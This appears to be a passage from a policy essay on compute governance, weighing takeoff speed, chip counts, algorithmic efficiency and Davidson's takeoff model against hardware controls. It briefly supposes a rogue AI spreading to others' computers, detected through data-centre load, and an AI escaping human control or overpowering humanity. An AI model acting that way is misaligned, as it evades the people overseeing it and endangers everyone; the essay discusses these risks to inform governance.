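Manheim's argument depends partly on how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals. If ordinary training does this by default, governments have little to do once takeoff is well under way. If researchers can find methods that work, governments have to make sure that every early developer uses them. If safety requires mathematical proof, which nobody can yet provide, almost all early attempts would be dangerous, and governments would have to prevent them. If takeoff were also fast, he thought, governments could act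 only before the dangerous system existed, perhaps through intensive monitoring or limits on compute.

He conceded in a footnote that most governance work matters only if takeoff is slow or safety is fairly easy, and that some of it could do harm otherwise. His examples of work that helps in every case were monitoring of compute and capabilities, much better computer security at AI companies, and norms of care in developing and testing AI.

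### Speed and the number of chips

Limits on compute can prevent someone from building a dangerous system only if the system needs a lot of compute. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in ninety days. To finish in that time, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 320,000 such chips, while a run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 32.

Compute governance works best if takeoff is gradual and needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Governments then have time to correct their mistakes, as the United States did when it took a year to close the H800 loophole. They can also count chips, train inspectors and negotiate with allies while AI improves.

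Suppose takeoff lasts weeks but needs an enormous data centre. Rules already in force would still help, because officials would know where the large data centres were and could have required each one to install an emergency cut-off. Those rules would have to cover domestic developers as well as exports.

An AI that spread to other people's computers would be harder to stop. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (June 2023), Heim was fairly optimistic about detecting such an AI. He expected most data centres to use at least 80% of their capacity, so a rogue program would displace other work and somebody would notice. He also favoured a "big red off switch", which he admitted no data-centre operator wants.

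If takeoff is fast and needs only 32 chips, hardware controls fail. Inspectors can't find one small cluster among millions of chips, and a government that had started years earlier would do little better. Manheim's other measures might still help, since good security could at least keep a leading company's methods from reaching everyone who has a small cluster.

If takeoff were fast rather than gradual but still needed huge data centres, governments would lose only the measures they had not yet prepared, whereas they would lose nearly all their measures if 32 chips were enough. Whether compute governance works therefore depends more on how much compute dangerous AI needs than on how fast takeoff is.

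### Davidson's model of takeoff

Compute and takeoff speed are also connected. Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, worked out the connection in a model of which he presented a draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. An AI's ability in this model depends on the effective compute used to train it:

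effective compute = compute × quality of algorithms

The length of takeoff, which he measures from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, depends on how much more effective compute the later AI needs, which he calls the difficulty gap, and on how quickly effective compute grows:

length of takeoff = difficulty gap / yearly growth in effective compute

He measures both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three sets of figures.

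| Case | Difficulty gap | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 order of magnitude | 2 | about 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | about 16 years |

The median growth rate is a factor of 20 a year. Davidson expected more spending to contribute a factor of 2, cheaper compute 1.6 and better algorithms 6.3. Over the previous decade the total had been about 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of only about 2.5. He expected faster progress during takeoff because AI would help improve both chips and algorithms. This would outweigh slower growth in spending as developers reached the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply.

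On these figures, if a government froze compute at the start of a median takeoff, algorithms would still contribute a factor of 6.3 a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. Takeoff would last roughly 3.5 / 0.8 ≈ 4.4 years instead of 2.7, a gain of about twenty months. But fewer chips might also slow the search for better algorithms. If they halved its pace to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff would last almost nine years, a gain of about six years. The delay from a freeze therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress needs chips.

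Davidson's model also shows that takeoff can be fast without sudden jumps. He put the probability of a takeoff in under one year at about 15%, and in under five years at about 60%. In the shortest takeoffs, a developer quickly claims a much larger share of the world's existing chips. A limit on the size of a single training run would directly prevent that if the government had already adopted it.

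Governments may also notice less than Christiano's argument suggests. Davidson thought that if AI shared people's goals, businesses would take about ten years to use it across most of the economy, though AI would become able to do that work in about three. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could overpower humanity, so officials who waited for a boom in output might wait too long.

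### A common cause

The same model may explain why faith in chip controls and belief in a gradual takeoff rose together. Davidson's median estimate was that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. When he lowered the estimate to 10³¹, takeoff became significantly faster, because if human-level AI is easy to develop, it can't be vastly harder to develop than slightly weaker AI. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming a requirement of at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

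A large need for compute makes takeoff slower and chips worth controlling, so the scaling laws could encourage both belief in a gradual takeoff and support for compute governance. If people who hold one view tend to hold the other, that is only weak evidence that the extra time persuaded them.

Conversely, if researchers found that human-level AI needs much less compute than they had thought, they should expect both a faster takeoff, which would leave less time for policy, and less effective compute controls.

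Compute needs and takeoff speed are only loosely connected, though. AI may be far better suited to some tasks than others, so it could automate a fifth of all work long before the rest, whatever the total compute. A system that needs enormous compute can also take off quickly if the chips are already installed. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposals fit that combination of high compute needs and fast takeoff.

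### Whether scarce chips would slow AI that improves itself

In a software-driven takeoff, AI takes over the work of AI researchers and improves its own algorithms without a matching increase in chips. Yudkowsky expected something like this in 2013. The common objection is that researchers have to test ideas in experiments, which use compute, so millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting for results.

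Davidson set out the economists' form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists often model output with a formula that has a parameter ρ (rho) for how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of software progress, however many researchers join in. When compute and research labour have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is

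maximum pace = 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's

Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to American factories, where one study's estimate of how well workers and machinery replace each other corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast as today. The ceiling rises to 32 times with a ρ of −0.2 and to 1,024 times with −0.1. Small differences in ρ, which nobody has measured well, therefore lead to very different futures.

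Davidson doubted that factories were a good guide. The studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. And a factory's machines stay the same, whereas an algorithm twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. He thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0, in which case scarce compute would matter little at first but might stop the acceleration later. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

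Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered a smaller acceleration. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

Past discoveries offer some evidence. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted improvements to language models by whether they help at small scale (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). They tested several on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at small scale together cut compute by a factor of 3.5. The transformer, which shows its full advantage only in large models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson concluded that hardware controls would slow progress by making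 the biggest improvements harder to find and check, but would probably not halt it.

The transformer is an awkward example for him, however, because one modern chip could repeat its inventors' training run in under six hours. Chip controls may not stop people from coming up with such an idea, though they are good at preventing people from exploiting it.

Davidson had another objection to the claim that progress depends on large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so developers can run fewer experiments near that size, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson answered that what leading companies now call a small experiment can use hundreds of H100s, enough to show which ideas will work at full scale.

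Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They used data on staff, pay, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above one, but mostly can't if it is below one.

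The estimates were 2.58 in one model and −0.10 in another. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically no different from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The first model uses raw compute as its input. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies had shifted towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. The second model uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than pay, and companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that they needed the experiments.

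The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that share changed over time, both results could be wrong.

The most recent attempt starts from the feedback itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. Leaving aside some complications, their condition is

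r × a × c > 1

where *r* is how strongly research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, *a* is how strongly more capable AI adds to research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms raise AI's capability. This resembles Yudkowsky's *k*, the number that decided whether his nuclear pile died out or ran away. Scarce compute enters the formula mainly by lowering *a*, because clever AI adds less to research when it has to queue for chips.

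They calculated that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Progress was therefore not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but the effect had been growing, and they did not rule out that it would soon reach 15%. They called the calculation tentative. A model published a month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it doesn't help answer this question.

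Even if research labour can replace compute, automated researchers still need compute to run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals the quality of the algorithms times the compute available to run the researchers, divided by the compute each one uses. A company with a tenth of the chips starts with a tenth of the researchers, and makes up the difference once its algorithms have become ten times as efficient. Controls would then cause a delay at the beginning. They would also interrupt a slower feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which companies earn more from better AI and spend the money on more chips.

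### Limits on compute for automated research

Export licences and training thresholds don't restrict what a company does with chips it already owns. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development, suggests rules that would. The group proposed them tentatively, after about a week's work:

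- a temporary pause, in which companies could use their chips only to serve customers;
- a requirement to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they publish;
- a rule that companies may use AI in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe, such as 1% a month for each company, which independent assessors would estimate.

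The 70% and 25% minimums would leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would unintentionally contribute the equivalent of another 5%. Publishing the results is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research, because a company gains little from capability research that its competitors can read.

The nine-month rule is well suited to uncertainty about takeoff speed. It is a small handicap if AI improves slowly, because a model from nine months ago is then nearly as good as the newest one, but a huge handicap if AI is rapidly improving itself. People who disagree about takeoff speed could therefore accept the same rule, although auditors would need to see what each company's AI was working on.

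The AI Futures Project thought the US government could impose a pause right away with little preparation. It also estimated that if American companies halted, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up. A limit on American companies alone therefore can't gain much more than a year.

### Better algorithms weaken the lever

Every limit on compute loses force as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold in

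t = log(10) / log(g) years

This takes about 2.1 years at a gain of 3 times a year, 1.3 years at 6 times and 0.8 years at 16 times. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3 times a year for pre-training alone, and of 3.5 and 10 times a year for all methods together. The table starts with an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 32,000 chips running for ninety days, and does not include improvements in the chips.

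| Yearly gain | Tenfold fall | Until 32 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |

The gap between the slowest and fastest rates is wide enough to change the policy. At the slowest rate, a government that controls large clusters has about six years before someone with 32 chips can develop a dangerous capability. At the fastest rate, it has two and a half years, which is less time than some laws take to pass and come into force.

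These dates may be too early for small groups. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.5 a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 at the frontier. Someone with a few dozen chips can't copy a saving that works only with thousands. At the slower rate, a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes 5.7 years.

Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, combine hardware and algorithms in one measure, the ability a developer gets for its money. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

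Heim and Pilz point out that such gains let more people reach an existing ability and let the biggest spenders reach new ones. If everyone's methods improve equally, the largest developers stay in front and are the first to meet each new danger. A government that supervises them gets a warning before the ability spreads and can use that time to prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the better models. For instance, a company could find and repair flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

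This answers the worry about who leads, but only part of the worry about harm. Being ahead doesn't help much against a weapon that is easier to use than to defend against, and Heim and Pilz thought some areas of biotechnology might favour attackers in this way. The interval also disappears if a leading developer publishes its model. An AI that escapes human control could do its damage before anyone has built a defence, even if its developer is small.

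Heim presented compute governance as temporary. In the 2023 interview he said it "buys us a couple of more years", and mentioned 10, 20 or 30 without committing to a figure. Wiblin and Harris introduced the interview with an estimate that home computers might be able to train dangerous models in a decade or two. That estimate is close to the table's 9.4 years at the slowest rate, but much too long at the faster rates.

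In the meantime, he wanted to take advantage of how few large users there were. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for several months at a time. Cloud providers could report who these customers were and cut them off at any moment, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. For later years, Wiblin and Heim could suggest only that governments and large companies keep better AI than criminals have and use it for defence. Neither found that reassuring, because people would be too slow to take part in a contest between AI systems.

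### Acting early and the overhang objection

If limits on compute only delay AI development, governments have to decide when to impose them. One argument for waiting is that limits could make the eventual takeoff faster. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more numerous while the limit was in force, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. This is a version of Bostrom's hardware overhang. If a cap held training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP while developers acquired enough chips for 10²⁸, lifting it would allow a hundredfold jump in training compute. In Davidson's median takeoff, effective compute takes about a year and a half to grow that much.

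Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replied that the objection is right only if transformative AI arrives after developers have reached the limit of what they can spend on compute. Developers now increase compute mainly by spending more, but once they reach that limit, training runs will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. Using up the room for growth now would make a takeoff after that point slower. If transformative AI arrives before then, there is plenty of room for a jump either way, and faster progress mostly makes the danger arrive sooner.

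He couldn't rule out an early arrival, and thought it would be worse to impose limits too late than too early. Acting too late is a mistake that can't be repaired, while anyone who evaded early limits could not yet build anything that threatened human survival. He also noted that algorithms would keep improving under a cap, so nobody can stay at the last safe moment indefinitely to study it. Anyone who wants more time near the end therefore has to start slowing down before it is obvious that the end is near.

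At least one supporter of compute limits, Gloor, expected a fairly sudden change in what AI could do and found a gradual takeoff unconvincing. He gave public attention as a reason to act early. He thought ChatGPT had made officials willing to listen, and he worried that they might stop.

His reply doesn't address limits that take effect and later collapse. AI Futures Project warned that an international agreement could leave a large amount of compute not being used to improve AI, which could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. To guard against this, the group had earlier proposed that the parties be able to destroy each other's chips. Restricting chip production would also reduce the amount of compute available for such a takeoff, because the stock of chips can keep growing if only their use is limited.

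### The years before a safeguard works

Some measures need little preparation. For example, a government can count most large data centres without anyone's help, because their size and heat make them easy to detect. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests that American intelligence agencies start a registry of the world's AI chips this way. Marsh also thinks existing law probably allows the government to demand the domestic figures from companies.

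Safeguards inside the chip take much longer. Engineers must design them and test them against attackers, governments must require them, and manufacturers must build them into a new generation of chips. Heim warned in the interview that policymakers tend to trust hardware too easily, and said the iPhone took years to become as secure as it is.

Older chips then remain in use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If every new chip had a safeguard from a certain date and no old ones wore out, chips without it would make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. But there would be as many of them as before, and with algorithms improving threefold a year, they could do nine times as much after two years. A safeguard on new chips is therefore better for controlling frontier AI than for preventing a determined group from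 reaching a given capability with old chips.

Marsh proposes adapting existing data centres so they can run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could keep earning money during an agreement, which would give them less reason to fight it. The equipment does not exist yet, and a government would have to train several thousand people to install and inspect it. He argues for starting soon because verifying an agreement gets harder as China builds its own chip supply chain and there are more chips to track every year.

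In Davidson's median estimate, takeoff lasts about three years. A government that began designing a chip safeguard when takeoff started might have it in new chips near the end. Manheim's advice to do the work beforehand therefore also applies to many gradual takeoffs. Extra years during takeoff help most with measures already half finished, such as closing a loophole, hiring auditors or lowering a threshold.

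### Multiplying time by levers

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to divide the credit between time and levers. Suppose that policy succeeds only if governments have enough time to act and also have a workable measure, and that the two are independent. The chance of success is then

chance of success = chance of enough time × chance of a workable measure

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

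| | Enough time | Workable measure | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | |
| More time only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Better measure only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Either change alone adds 0.04. Together they add 0.16, and half of that, 0.08, appears only when both happen. That half can't be credited to either change alone, just as a field's area can't be credited to its length or width alone. A funder who ignored policy at 0.02 could reasonably take it up at 0.18 without being able to name one change as the reason.

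The two chances are correlated, which the calculation leaves out. If AI needs a great deal of compute, governments are more likely to have both enough time and a workable measure. In the extreme case, where a measure is workable only in futures that also have enough time, the probability of success after both changes is 0.3 instead of 0.18.

It also assumes that a measure is worthless without time, which Manheim disputed. If a workable measure instead succeeds half as often when time is short, because governments sometimes have it in place beforehand, the chance of success starts at 0.06. More time alone raises it to 0.08, a better measure alone raises it to 0.18, and both together raise it to 0.24. The better measure alone therefore adds six times as much as more time alone.
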